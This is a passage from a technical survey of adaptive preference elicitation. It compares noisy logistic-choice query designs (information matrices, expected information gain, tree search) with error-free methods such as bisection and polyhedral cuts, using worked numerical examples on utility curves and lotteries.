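Every positive γ solves these equations with the same utilities, 0.3 and 0.8, so the answers determine the normalised utility but not σ. More ties wouldn't help, because multiplying all the scaled utilities by the same number preserves every tie. Ties alone therefore can't give the information matrix full rank. The equations also hold when γ is zero, so the analyst couldn't distinguish this decision-maker from someone who tosses a coin for every answer.

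Learning σ requires queries in which one option is clearly better. If the utility gap is t times σ, an answer's information about σ is t² · p(1 − p)/σ². This is zero for a tie and highest when t is about 2.4, where the decision-maker picks the better option 92% of the time. One such query offers a sure 75 or a 32% chance of 100. With a much larger gap, the answer is too predictable to reveal much about σ.

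Even an analyst who only wants u needs σ to tell how far to trust the answers and how many more to collect.

### Scoring queries with the information matrix

With several unknowns, the information in K queries is a matrix:

Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k) · x_k x_kᵀ

where x_k lists the probability differences in query k. Chen and Liu describe two standard ways of reducing the matrix to a single score. *D-optimal* design maximizes its determinant, which makes the confidence region for all the scaled utilities together as small as possible. *E-optimal* design maximizes its smallest eigenvalue, which improves the combination of utilities that the analyst knows least about. Either way, the analyst fits the model to the answers so far, uses the fit to predict p for each candidate query, adds the candidate's term to the matrix and picks the candidate with the best score.

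In the running example, the analyst estimated the utilities from three queries with 100 answers each. Suppose there is time to ask a fourth query 100 times. The table shows the predicted effect, calculated from the true utilities.

| Fourth query | First option chosen | Determinant multiplied by | Smallest eigenvalue multiplied by | Margin for u(50) | Margin for σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1 | ±0.110 | ±0.065 |
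| Sure 50 or 30% chance of 100 | 50% | 3.0 | 1.4 | ±0.064 | ±0.057 |
| 50% chance of 50 or 15% chance of 100 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.2 | ±0.090 | ±0.061 |
| Sure 50 or 10% chance of 100 | 73% | 4.2 | 2.3 | ±0.063 | ±0.045 |
| Sure 75 or 32% chance of 100 | 92% | 2.1 | 1.9 | ±0.101 | ±0.049 |

Both rules rank the query with the 10% chance first, although it isn't a tie. It measures u(50) as well as the tie does and σ considerably better. The determinant rule ranks the tie second, while the smallest-eigenvalue rule ranks the query about 75 second, because the combination of parameters that the analyst knows least about is mostly the amount of noise.

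The weights p(1 − p) depend on the utilities the analyst is trying to find, so a poor early estimate leads to poorly chosen queries. Chen and Liu avoid this by leaving the weights out. They suggest choosing each new query to have the largest possible component along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Ideally, each query would be orthogonal to the earlier ones.

Ignoring the weights can lead an analyst to choose queries whose answers are almost entirely predictable, such as "50 or nothing", "75 or nothing" and "100 or nothing". These queries are orthogonal, and the smallest eigenvalue of their unweighted matrix is 0.33, compared with 0.015 for the three queries in the running example. With the weights included, the smallest eigenvalue is slightly lower than for the running example's queries, and the determinant is about 63 times smaller. The unweighted matrix is useful for spotting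 redundant queries, but an analyst with even a rough estimate of the utilities should use the weights.

### Expected information gain

A Bayesian analyst, who has a probability distribution over utility functions, can score a query by how much its answer should reduce their uncertainty. The calculation starts by drawing many utility functions from the current distribution and computing p under each. The expected gain, in bits, is then

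H(average p) − average H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The first term is the analyst's total uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the part that would remain even if they knew the utility function. The difference is how much they can expect to learn about the utility function from the answer.

Suppose the analyst thinks u(50) is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and σ is 0.2. In a choice between a sure 50 and a 30% chance of 100, the decision-maker takes the sure 50 with probability 27% if u(50) is 0.1 and 73% if it is 0.5. The expected information gain about u(50) is 0.16 bits. An error-free answer would reveal which value is correct and so provide a full bit. If the analyst already knew that u(50) was 0.3 and σ was 0.2, the same query would provide no information, although the answer would be just as hard to predict.

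This rule needs no particular form of utility, and neither do the matrix rules once the breakpoints are fixed.

### Learning the whole utility or making one decision

The rules so far are designed to learn the whole utility function. This makes sense when the analyst doesn't yet know how the function will be used, or when the decision depends on most of it, as in choosing a portfolio. If the decision-maker only wants to find the best of five flats, much of that effort is wasted. The analyst doesn't need to know exactly how bad the worst flat is, and if the two best flats are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the decision-maker gets. An information rule would still give a high score to comparing those two, because the answer is hard to predict. Algorithms with low regret concentrate on the leading options to avoid this wasted effort.

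The corresponding Bayesian rule chooses the query expected to improve the final decision most. For each possible answer, the analyst updates the distribution and finds the highest expected utility among the options. The query's expected improvement is the average of these values over the possible answers, minus the highest expected utility available now.

With noisy answers, this rule can stop too early. Suppose the final decision is between a sure 75 and a 60% chance of 100, and the analyst thinks u(75) is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The average is 0.7, which is above the lottery's expected utility of 0.6, so the analyst would recommend the sure 75. The analyst could first ask the decision-maker to choose between a sure 75 and a 70% chance of 100, again with σ at 0.2. If the decision-maker takes the 70% lottery, the average falls to 0.61, which is still above 0.6. No single answer can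 change the recommendation, so the query has zero value under the rule. But if the decision-maker were asked twice and took the 70% lottery both times, the average would fall to 0.55 and the recommendation would change. Asking twice raises the expected utility of the final choice by about 0.016.

### Planning several questions ahead

Looking ahead solves this problem, but the number of possible interviews is enormous. Eight alternatives form 28 pairs, and there are about 125 billion ways to ask about eight different pairs in order, before counting the possible answers. In *Preference Construction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explore only the promising part of this space with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method also used by the Go program AlphaGo.

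The search builds a tree with the answers collected so far at its root and possible next questions as branches. It repeatedly follows the branches with the best scores to a question that it hasn't fully explored, adds a new question there, completes the interview with random questions and simulated answers, and uses the result to update the average for every question along the path. A question's score is its average result so far plus a bonus if the search has rarely tried it. When the search reaches its computing limit, the analyst asks whichever possible next question has the highest average result. After the real answer arrives, the search starts again.

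The method scores each simulated interview by how much it reduces the variance of the distribution over utility functions, so it aims to learn the whole utility function. Wang and colleagues approximate that distribution with a simple formula that takes less than a second to fit, which makes it practical to run so many simulations.

Tests of the tree search method used problems with 6 to 10 alternatives and 2 to 5 attributes, and measured the remaining uncertainty after 2, 4, 6 and 8 questions. The six methods compared with it included random questions, two rules that look one question ahead and versions of those rules that look further. On average, tree search left the least uncertainty about the utility function, the preferences within pairs and the ranks of the alternatives, while random questions left the most. In most settings, the advantage of tree search grew with the number of questions,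 as expected from a method that plans ahead. However, all three measures describe only how certain the model is, so they don't show whether its estimates are correct.

The method assumes that utility is a sum of one function per attribute. Each function can take any increasing piecewise-linear shape, but the attributes can't interact. The method also fixes the noise parameter σ at 1 while utilities run from 0 to 1. At that noise level, a decision-maker would pick the best conceivable option over the worst only 73% of the time, so the model treats each answer as weak evidence. The simulated answers are less noisy. The search predicts an answer from the share of sampled utility functions that favour each option, which leaves out response error. For a consistent decision-maker, an analyst would do better to estimate σ and use the same value for both learning from answers and predicting them.

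### Adding breakpoints as the interview goes on

The methods above start with a fixed list of breakpoints or a fixed set of alternatives. To learn a whole curve, the analyst must also add breakpoints, each of which adds an unknown. Chen and Liu propose doing this in rounds. If a round starts with N breakpoints, the analyst asks N − 1 queries about them, as diverse as possible, and then one exploratory query that introduces a new payoff, such as the midpoint of the widest gap. The next round has N + 1 breakpoints and a completely new set of diverse queries.

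A round with N breakpoints therefore takes N queries, and every round is one query longer than the last. Starting from N₁ breakpoints, the total after R rounds is

K = N₁ + (N₁ + 1) + … + (N₁ + R − 1) = R·N₁ + R(R − 1)/2

The number of breakpoints grows linearly with the number of rounds, R, while the number of queries grows like R². In the running example, which starts with four payoffs, ten rounds take 85 queries and twenty take 270.

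The error bound levels off in this scheme because the number of queries, K, is only about half of N², where N is the number of breakpoints. The ratio N/K goes to zero, which is Chen and Liu's condition for the error to vanish, but the smallest eigenvalue also falls, so K has to grow faster than N². One remedy would be to ask every query in round r about r times, which makes the total after R rounds grow like R³. Chen and Liu don't test the scheme in their simulations.

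### Chosen questions and received ones

Some analysts can't choose their queries. They might have only a record of which flats people picked from pairs that a website showed them. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) compare this passive setting with active learning, in which the analyst chooses every pair. They assume utility is a weighted sum of known attributes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

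If the answers are error-free, an analyst can learn from a reasonable number of received pairs to predict choices in further pairs from the same source. But it may be impossible to recover the weights, however many pairs arrive. For example, if one flat in every pair is cheaper, larger and closer to work, every decision-maker picks it whatever their weights, so the answers contain no information about the weights.

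An analyst who chooses the pairs can always recover the weights. Ge and colleagues use a search that roughly halves the range of possible weights along one dimension at a time. To estimate the weights of m attributes to within ε, the search needs on the order of m · log(√m/ε) error-free answers. For three attributes and an ε of 0.1, that is about eight answers.

The method handles noisy answers by repeating each query many times and trusting the majority. This works, but with σ at 0.2, the formula in its proof requires about 2,600 repetitions of each of the eight queries to be 95% sure of the result. A majority vote ignores the size of the majority, and the method repeats easy queries as often as hard ones. Maximum likelihood uses all the frequencies together, and the information formula suggests that a few hundred well-chosen answers would be enough.

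Noise can even help an analyst who can't choose which pairs people compare. Ge and colleagues point out that if the errors follow a known model, such as the logistic one, how often people pick the plainly better flat shows how much better it is. They cite earlier work by Zhu and colleagues showing that maximum likelihood then recovers the weights from the pairs the analyst is given, provided that those pairs vary in enough directions. Choosing the queries therefore helps most when the analyst doesn't want to rely on a particular error model.

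The results are for linear utilities, but they also apply to utility curves once the breakpoints are fixed, because expected utility is then a weighted sum of the chances of receiving at least each payoff. The weights are the steps in utility from one breakpoint to the next, which are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in the running example. Pairs of sure payments are like the flats in the example above, since everyone takes the larger sum. The results don't cover how to choose the breakpoints.

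### Tired decision-makers

The calculations so far treat σ as constant, but people may become careless in a long interview. The information an answer gives about utility is proportional to 1/σ², so doubling σ cuts it to a quarter. If σ rose by 2% with every query, an endless questionnaire would provide only as much information as 26 answers at the initial σ, and four-fifths of it would come from the first 40 queries. People can also become more consistent with practice, as they did in Spicer and colleagues' experiments.

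Good selection rules may make an interview more tiring, because they replace easy queries with choices between options the respondent values almost equally. Including some easier queries wastes little effort, because the analyst needs them to estimate σ anyway. It also makes sense to ask the most important queries early and repeat one or two of them at the end to check whether the answers have become noisier.

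### Rankings and adjustment questions

Another way to shorten the interview is to get more out of each question. The decision-maker could rank several options at once. With Gumbel errors, a ranking is equivalent to picking the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on, with Luce's formula giving the probability of each pick. For options that are about equally good, the information in a ranking of n options equals that in

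2 · (n − 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − … − 1/n)

pairwise answers. Ranking three options is worth about 2.3 comparisons, and ranking five is worth 5.4. Rankings therefore pay off if people can sort five options in less time than they need for five or six separate choices. An analyst who broke the ranking of five into its ten pairs and treated them as independent answers would count the evidence almost twice. Rankings also depend on the Gumbel assumption, which pairwise queries don't need.

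In an adjustment question, the person gives a number, such as the chance of winning 100 that they would find exactly as good as a sure 50. Suppose the error in this number follows the same logistic distribution, with scale σ, as the error in a comparison. The answer then provides 1/(3σ²) of information about u(50), while a comparison provides at most 1/(4σ²), when its two options are exactly tied. One adjustment is therefore as informative as about 1.3 comparisons between tied options. The advantage is larger at the start of the interview, when the analyst doesn't know where the tie is. If u(50) could be anything from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.2, an adjustment provides on average about twice as much information as a comparison between a sure 50 and a 50% chance of 100.

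Whether to ask for an adjustment or a comparison depends on how long each takes. An analyst can divide each question's expected information by its expected time and ask the question with the highest ratio. If an adjustment takes one and a half times as long as a comparison, starting with adjustments is better, then switching to comparisons once the estimates are good enough to identify pairs with nearly equal utility.

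Combining answers from different question types assumes that they all measure the same utility with the same noise. In Carbone and Hey's experiment, the estimates differed significantly depending on whether participants ranked lotteries or compared them in pairs, so an analyst who mixes question types should at least estimate a separate σ for each. If the estimated utilities still differ, combining the answers would average two different curves.

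## Interactive methods that assume error-free answers

If the decision-maker never makes a mistake, each answer permanently rules out every utility function that contradicts it. The analyst only has to track the *ambiguity set*, the utility functions that fit every answer so far, and doesn't need a noise scale or a likelihood. The methods in this section differ in how they choose queries to shrink that set.

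### Bisection

Suppose the decision-maker with the bill always answers correctly and the analyst wants to know u(75). The analyst repeatedly offers a choice between a sure 75 and a chance of winning 100, each time setting the chance at the midpoint of the range that is still possible.

| Query | Chance of 100 | Choice | Range left for u(75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | sure 75 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 75% | sure 75 | 0.75 to 1 |
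| 3 | 87.5% | lottery | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 4 | 81.25% | lottery | 0.75 to 0.8125 |
| … | | | |
| 10 | 79.98% | sure 75 | 0.7998 to 0.8008 |

Bisection leaves a range 1/1024 wide after ten answers. No other plan with ten two-way choices can guarantee a narrower range, because ten answers can form only 1,024 patterns. Bisection also assumes nothing about the shape of the utility function, except that 0 is the worst outcome and 100 the best.

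However, the ten answers barely constrain the utilities of other payoffs. If utility is increasing, they imply only that u(50) is at most about 0.8 and u(90) is at least about 0.8. Estimating the utilities of twenty payoffs to this precision would take 200 queries.

The analyst can also keep the chance fixed and bisect on the sure payment. With the chance at 50%, this finds the payment with a utility of 0.5. Repeating this for other chances produces breakpoints that are evenly spaced in utility instead of payoff, so they cluster where the curve is steep. For this decision-maker, many would lie close to 70.

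### What concavity adds when options have several attributes

An analyst who only has to find the best option on a list may not need to estimate utility. In 1984, Pekka Korhonen, Jyrki Wallenius and Stanley Zionts published a rule that discards options directly. It requires utility to be *quasi-concave*, meaning a blend of two options is always at least as good as the worse of the two. Every concave function has this property.

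Suppose the decision-maker prefers flat X to flat Y, and flat Z lies on the straight line from X through Y, beyond Y. Then Y is a blend of X and Z, so it must be at least as good as one of them. Since Y is worse than X, it must be at least as good as Z, and the analyst can discard Z without asking about it. If the decision-maker prefers several flats to Y, the analyst can discard a cone of points that starts at Y and opens away from those flats. When more of every attribute is better, the analyst can also discard anything worse than some point in the cone on every attribute. A single answer can therefore remove a large part of a long list.

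The rule can fail badly if the assumption is wrong. Suppose a pianist choosing a flat wants either space for a grand piano or practice rooms next door, and has little use for a compromise. Each flat has scores out of 10 for space and closeness to the practice rooms, and the pianist's utility is the sum of the squared scores.

| Flat | Space | Closeness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 | 68 |
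| Y | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Z | 1 | 9 | 82 |

The pianist correctly says that X is better than Y. The analyst then discards Z because it lies on the line from X through Y, even though Z is the best of the three flats.

The rule holds for a single sum of money, because every increasing function of one variable is quasi-concave. But it is useless there, since it implies only that if 75 is better than 50, then 25 is no better than 50. The rule is useful for lotteries over the same payoffs, and it still holds because expected utility is linear in the probabilities whatever the shape of the utility function.

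### The polyhedral method

Olivier Toubia, John Hauser and Duncan Simester published the polyhedral method for market research in 2004. It assumes that a customer's utility for a product is a weighted sum of the product's features. Each answer says that one weighted sum is at least as large as another, which is a linear inequality in the weights. Geometrically, it is a flat cut through the space of possible weights, so the ambiguity set is always a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, describe how the method chooses each query:

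1. Find the *analytic centre* of the polyhedron, the point where the product of the distances to all the faces is largest.
2. Fit an ellipsoid around the centre and find its longest axis, which is roughly the direction in which the weights are least certain.
3. Follow this axis both ways to the surface of the polyhedron. The two end points represent two possible customers who would have given all the same answers so far but have very different weights.
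4. For each of these customers, find the product they would like best among those with a utility of at most D to a customer at the centre.
5. Ask the real customer to choose between the two products, and discard all the weights that contradict the answer.

Both products normally use the whole budget D, so a customer at the centre would be indifferent between them. The cut therefore passes through the centre, and either answer removes a large part of the polyhedron. Ideally, the cut is also perpendicular to the longest axis, so the polyhedron doesn't become long and thin.

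Wei and colleagues say the method works very well in practice but is not guaranteed to converge. The products come from an optimization problem, so the cut may not be perpendicular to the axis, and successive cuts can be nearly parallel. Nearly parallel cuts keep narrowing the polyhedron in one direction and leave it wide in another.

### Extending the cuts to a curve of unknown shape

The polyhedral method needs a utility that is linear in its unknowns, which a utility curve for money normally isn't. Zhang and colleagues solve this by describing the curve through its steps between breakpoints, which they call increments. In the running example, these are v₁ = u(50) = 0.3, v₂ = u(75) − u(50) = 0.5 and v₃ = 1 − u(75) = 0.2. On a straight line between breakpoints, the utility of any payoff is a weighted sum of the increments, for instance

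u(65) = v₁ + 0.6·v₂

Every query offers a sure payment r₂ or a lottery that pays r₃ with probability p and r₁ otherwise. If the decision-maker takes the lottery, then

(1 − p)·u(r₁) + p·u(r₃) ≥ u(r₂)

which is again a linear inequality, so each answer cuts the set of possible increments.

Zhang and colleagues start with breakpoints at the two ends of the payoff range, halfway along it and three quarters of the way along. On a scale from 0 to 100, these are exactly the payoffs in the running example. The increments cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the ambiguity set is a triangle. Its centre has three equal increments, and the longest axis runs from (2/3, 0, 1/3) to (0, 2/3, 1/3). The analyst is therefore least certain about whether utility rises before 50 or after it. The procedure leads to these two queries:

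| Query | Choice | What the answer implies | Share of the triangle left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 50, or a 50% chance of 75 | lottery | v₂ ≥ v₁ | 50% |
| Sure 75, or a 70% chance of 100 and otherwise 50 | sure 75 | v₂ ≥ 2.33·v₃ | 21% |

After two answers, u(50) lies between 0 and 0.5 and u(75) between 0.7 and 1. Two bisection queries about 75 would have left 44% of the triangle and almost the full range for u(50). The polyhedral queries narrow the ranges of several utilities at once, which helps when there is time for only a few queries.

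A correct answer can mislead the analyst when a query uses a payoff that isn't a breakpoint. Suppose the analyst offers a choice between a sure 65 and a 50% chance of 100. A payment of 65 doesn't cover the bill, so u(65) is only a little above 0.3, and the decision-maker takes the lottery. An analyst who relies on the straight line between 50 and 75 would conclude that v₁ + 0.6·v₂ is at most 0.5. With the true increments it is 0.6, so the correct answer has removed the true utilities from the ambiguity set. Zhang and colleagues call this a *direction error*. Unlike a response error, it comes from the analyst's approximation rather than from the decision-maker.

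To prevent this, they add every new payoff to the list of breakpoints before making the cut. In the example, 65 becomes a breakpoint, v₂ splits into two increments, and the analyst rewrites the earlier inequalities for the longer list. The cut then depends on the actual utility of 65 and can't exclude the true utility function. The drawback is that a query may add an unknown as well as an inequality.

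Nearly all new breakpoints come from the sure payment. The method chooses this payment from payoffs whose utilities are evenly spaced under the current central estimate, so breakpoints gather where the estimated curve is steep. In one test with a very concave utility, every new breakpoint from the fifth query onwards was in the part of the payoff range where 99% of the rise in utility occurs.

The method still depends on utility never falling, because otherwise the increments could be negative and the initial ambiguity set would have no limits. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the method converges to the true utility but haven't proved it.

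### How it compares with random splits and bisection

In 2015, Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage chose queries by a simpler method, the *random relative utility split*. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the analyst draws two payoffs at random and asks the decision-maker to choose between a lottery over the two and the payoff halfway between them for certain. If the draw is 50 and 100, the sure payment is 75. The analyst doesn't know what fraction of the way from u(50) to u(100) u(75) lies, which is 71% for this decision-maker. The analyst sets the lottery's chance of the higher payoff at the middle of the range that earlier answers allow for this fraction. In an older version, the lottery always pays either the best or the worst outcome, and only the sure payment is random.

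Knowing the shape of the utility function makes a large difference to random splits. If the analyst knows that utility is concave, the midpoint payoff's utility must be at least halfway between the lowest and highest utilities, even before the first answer. Without a known shape or slope limit, earlier answers may reveal little about a newly drawn payoff, so each query can end up halving the range of a different payoff's utility.

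Zhang and colleagues compared random splits with the modified polyhedral method over 50 queries on a concave utility. Random splits reduced the ambiguity effectively when the analyst knew either the utility's shape or its maximum slope, and the polyhedral method did so without either piece of information. The comparison has no run of random splits without both pieces of information, so it doesn't show how much better the polyhedral method is on equal terms.

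They report more detailed results for an S-shaped utility:

| Queries | Largest error of the central estimate | Widest range left for any breakpoint's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.191 | 0.994 |
| 30 | 0.117 | 0.592 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.424 |
| 100 | 0.054 | 0.293 |

The central estimate is quite good after 50 answers, but the ambiguity set shrinks slowly. After ten answers, the utility of at least one breakpoint could still take almost any value.

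Bisecting on the sure payment would do better on the second measure. Seven answers locate, to within 1% of the payoff range, the sure payment that is as good as a given chance of the best payoff. Doing this for chances of 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% takes 63 answers. For this curve, those answers would confine utility to a band no more than 0.2 wide, and no more than 0.1 wide almost everywhere. The modified polyhedral method still has a range of 0.293 after 100 answers.

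Zhang and colleagues also tried mixing polyhedral queries with bisection on the probability. More bisection tightened the limits at existing breakpoints but added fewer new breakpoints. They didn't test bisection on the payment, which tightens the limits and also adds breakpoints.

### Deciding by the worst case

Interactive methods often stop while many utility functions are still possible, so the analyst needs some way to make a recommendation. Armbruster and Delage's answer is *preference robust optimization*. For each option, the analyst finds the lowest expected utility that any function in the ambiguity set gives it, then recommends the option for which this worst case is best:

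maximize over options z: the minimum over u in the ambiguity set of E[u(z)]

The worst-case rule protects the decision-maker from an analyst who guesses the wrong utility function, but it can be too cautious. After the two polyhedral answers in the running example, u(75) could be as low as 0.7, so the rule recommends a 75% chance of 100 over a sure 75. The decision-maker would prefer the sure 75, which has a utility of 0.8. The analytic centre of the ambiguity set puts u(75) at about 0.90 and leads to the right recommendation.

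Zhang and colleagues propose two compromises between the centre and the worst case. One lets a limited number of increments vary as far as the answers allow and fixes the rest at their central values. The other narrows the allowed variation of the increments by different proportions, so it tightens the set more gradually. Both give less cautious recommendations, but they can exclude the true utility function even when every answer is correct.

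They tested the second compromise by choosing portfolios from ten financial indices, using monthly data for 2015–2019 and a simulated investor's answers. After 50 queries, portfolios for two S-shaped utilities earned about as much as portfolios based on the true utility, whatever the level of caution. For a concave utility, the fully cautious portfolio differed noticeably from the one based on the true utility until they also limited the variance. In a comparison after 30 queries, portfolios based on random splits were more sensitive to the level of caution. The returns are unrealistic because four of the ten indices are the VIX volatility index and three Treasury yields, which an investor can't buy directly.

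### Fixing the cuts before the queries

Wei and colleagues address the missing guarantee by reversing the order of the polyhedral method. They first decide where to cut, then construct a query that produces exactly that cut. If n increments are free to vary, each round makes n mutually perpendicular cuts through the centre of the smallest ball containing the ambiguity set.

These cuts divide the ball into 2ⁿ equal pieces, and the answers show which piece contains the true increments. A smaller ball can always enclose that piece, so after k rounds the radius is at most

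r₀ · (1 − 1/n)^(k/2)

where r₀ is the radius at the start. The ambiguity set must therefore shrink to a single point. Wei and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for a polyhedral method with adaptive pairwise queries.

The guaranteed rate is slow when there are many unknowns. With two free increments, as in the running example, four queries halve the radius, but with ten, guaranteeing the same reduction takes 14 rounds, or 140 queries. Bisecting the utility of each of ten breakpoints once takes only ten queries and halves all ten ranges. The real ambiguity set often shrinks much faster than the formula implies, but for fixed breakpoints bisection has the better guarantee.

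The queries can also be very awkward. The two lotteries may together need many outcomes to match any possible cut. One query in Wei and colleagues' example is a choice between a 75.1% chance of 0.5 and a lottery with a 24.6% chance of 1.5 and a 0.3% chance of 2.5. They acknowledge that such queries may lead to more wrong answers.

In their tests, the new method was steadier than the original polyhedral method but not always faster. On a deliberately long and narrow ambiguity set, the original method's first four cuts were nearly parallel and left u at the first breakpoint as uncertain as before. The original method reduced the uncertainty about other payoffs faster at first, but after 12 queries the two methods did not differ importantly. In a second test, 100 simulated customers compared wireless headsets with four attributes. The new method needed about 10 queries to establish for every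 customer whether each attribute raised or lowered utility, well below the theoretical limit of 39. Its estimates were generally closer to the true utilities than the original method's.

For a curve of unknown shape, Wei and colleagues add breakpoints between rounds of cuts. They avoid direction errors by using only existing breakpoints as payoffs. When the ambiguity set is small enough, they add a breakpoint in the middle of the widest gap before continuing. They prove that the estimates converge to the true utility if it never decreases and the analyst knows a bound on its slope. Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't require that bound, but it has no convergence proof.

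Always splitting the widest gap can waste many queries. In one test, the payoffs ranged from 0 to 4, but 97% of the rise in utility was below 0.6. Wei and colleagues tried two sets of starting breakpoints. The table shows the largest error that any utility function still in the ambiguity set could have.

| Starting breakpoints | Early on | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.6, 2, 4 | 0.46 (4 queries) | 0.38 (62 queries) | 0.20 (100 queries) |
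| 0, 3, 3.5, 4 | 0.83 (4 queries) | 0.25 (54 queries) | 0.24 (88 queries) |

The first set looks more sensible, but the gap from 0 to 0.6 was narrower than the others, so the method didn't split it until after 62 queries. By then it had measured the flat part of the curve in great detail. Zhang and colleagues' rule, which places breakpoints where the estimated utility rises fastest, would probably have reached the steep part much sooner.

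Guaranteed convergence is even slower here than with fixed breakpoints. After n rounds, the guaranteed error falls like 1/√n, while the number of queries needed to guarantee it grows like n³. Halving the guaranteed error can therefore take about 64 times as many queries. With the same slope limit, an analyst who bisects evenly spaced payoffs needs only a little more than twice as many queries to halve it.

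### Correct answers from someone who doesn't maximize expected utility

All the lottery-based methods above assume expected utility. If that assumption is false, they can give wrong results even when the decision-maker makes no mistakes. The best-known alternative, *cumulative prospect theory*, measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and replaces stated probabilities with subjective decision weights, which may differ between gains and losses.

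Suppose the decision-maker in the running example still values 50 at 0.3 and 75 at 0.8, but weights probabilities using Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's formula. With their estimate for gains, the decision-maker treats a 95% chance of 100 as if it were about 79%. Bisection therefore puts u(75) at about 0.95 instead of 0.8, and u(50) at about 0.27 instead of 0.3. More queries of the same kind would only narrow the estimates around these wrong values.

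Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, extend the polyhedral method to cumulative prospect theory. The analyst has to learn the probability weights as well as the utilities. A lottery's value depends on products of the two, so the answer to an ordinary query no longer gives a linear inequality. Zhang, Delage and Xu design four types of query that keep the inequalities linear. They first learn the weights together with the utilities of gains or of losses, then use the weights to design queries about the whole utility curve.

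They also compare how much cash someone must add, under different theories, to make the same financial position acceptable. The position has a 66% chance of losing 0.4, a 33% chance of losing 0.5 and a 1% chance of losing nothing.

| Theory | Distorts probabilities | Curved utility | Cash needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | no | yes | 0.4441 |
| Distorted probabilities only | yes | no | 0.4282 |
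| Rank-dependent utility | yes, one weighting function | yes | 0.4451 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | yes, separate functions for gains and losses | yes | 0.4491 |

Prospect theory requires more cash than expected utility mainly because it gives the 33% chance of the largest loss a weight of about 40%. Zhang, Delage and Xu conclude that the simpler theories are not adequate substitutes for someone who follows prospect theory. In this example, the cash required under prospect theory and expected utility differs by only about 1%, much less than the error in u(75) above. But all four calculations use known functions, so they don't include the error from eliciting a utility function under the wrong theory.

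An analyst can sometimes detect that the theory is wrong by varying the form of the queries. After the bisection above, the analyst could offer a choice between a sure 50 and a 35% chance of 75. According to the recorded utilities, the decision-maker should take the lottery, since its expected utility is 0.35 × 0.95, or about 0.33, and u(50) is only 0.27. The decision-maker takes the sure 50 instead, because a 35% chance feels like 34% and, with their actual utilities, 0.34 × 0.8 is less than 0.3. No utility function fits all the answers, so the ambiguity set is empty, even though every answer accurately reported the decision-maker's preference.

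## How error-free methods and the logistic model compare when answers can be wrong

If an analyst treats every answer as correct, a single wrong answer removes the decision-maker's utility function from the ambiguity set. Later answers can't restore it, because answers can only remove functions.

### What one wrong answer does to bisection

Suppose an analyst uses bisection to find u(75) for the decision-maker with the bill, but σ is now 0.2. The first query offers a sure 75 or a 50% chance of 100. The sure 75 is better by 0.3, so the decision-maker takes it 82% of the time. They take the lottery the other 18% of the time, and the analyst then concludes that u(75) is at most 0.5, although it is 0.8.

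Later correct answers don't undo the earlier error. The analyst next offers a 25%, a 37.5% and a 43.75% chance of 100, and the decision-maker correctly takes the sure 75 each time. The range is now 0.4375 to 0.5, and further correct answers only push the estimate closer to 0.5. About 13% of interviews would begin with these four answers. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) describes the same problem in the polyhedral method, where the best remaining estimate after a wrong choice lies on the border of the polyhedron.

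Every query splits the remaining range, so either answer leaves some utility functions in the set and no sequence of answers looks inconsistent. The analyst's only clue that the first answer was wrong is a long run of answers in the same direction. Repeating the first query would probably expose the mistake, but an analyst who trusts every answer has no reason to repeat a query.

Mistakes are also likely, because bisection places each query in the middle of the remaining range. As that range narrows around the true value, the two options become almost equally good, and people answer such queries least reliably.

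| Query | Chance of 100 | Utility gap | Correct answer | All answers so far correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.3 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.05 | 56% | 46% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.075 | 59% | 27% |
| 4 | 81.25% | 0.0125 | 52% | 14% |
| … | | | | |
| 10 | 79.98% | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.2% |

After ten answers, the analyst reports a range less than 0.001 wide, which contains the true value in about one in 420 interviews. The polyhedral method has the same weakness. Its first two queries in the running example have utility gaps of 0.1 and 0.01, so both cuts keep the true utility function only 32% of the time. The problem doesn't depend on the logistic model either. If people had a one-in-nine chance of error on every query, as Spicer and colleagues' first experiment roughly implies, they would answer ten queries without a mistake 31% of the time.

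Late mistakes cause much less error than early ones. A wrong answer to the fourth query leaves a range that starts at 0.8125, only 0.0125 above the true value. Across all possible sequences of answers, the root-mean-square error of the final value is about 0.18. The best possible estimate from ten noisy answers near the tie has a typical error of about 0.13, so bisection is a reasonable way to get a rough first guess. But after 100 queries, bisection's error would still be about 0.18, while the best estimate's would have fallen to 0.04.

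### What accuracy costs

An error-free answer can halve the remaining range, so the number of answers needed grows in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the desired accuracy. With logistic errors, the analyst has to average out the noise. The standard error of the estimate of u(75) after n answers near the tie is 2σ/√n, so a 95% margin of error of ε requires about 15σ²/ε² answers.

| Accuracy for u(75) | Queries if answers are error-free | Queries if σ = 0.2 |
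|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 3 | 60 |
| ±0.05 | 4 | 250 |
| ±0.01 | 6 | 6,100 |
| ±0.001 | 9 | 615,000 |

The figures in the last column are optimistic because they are for an analyst who knows σ and asks only about near-ties. They also depend heavily on σ. With a σ of 0.02, an accuracy of ±0.01 would take about 60 answers, and noise would hardly matter at ±0.1. Error-free methods therefore work well as long as the remaining range is much wider than σ.

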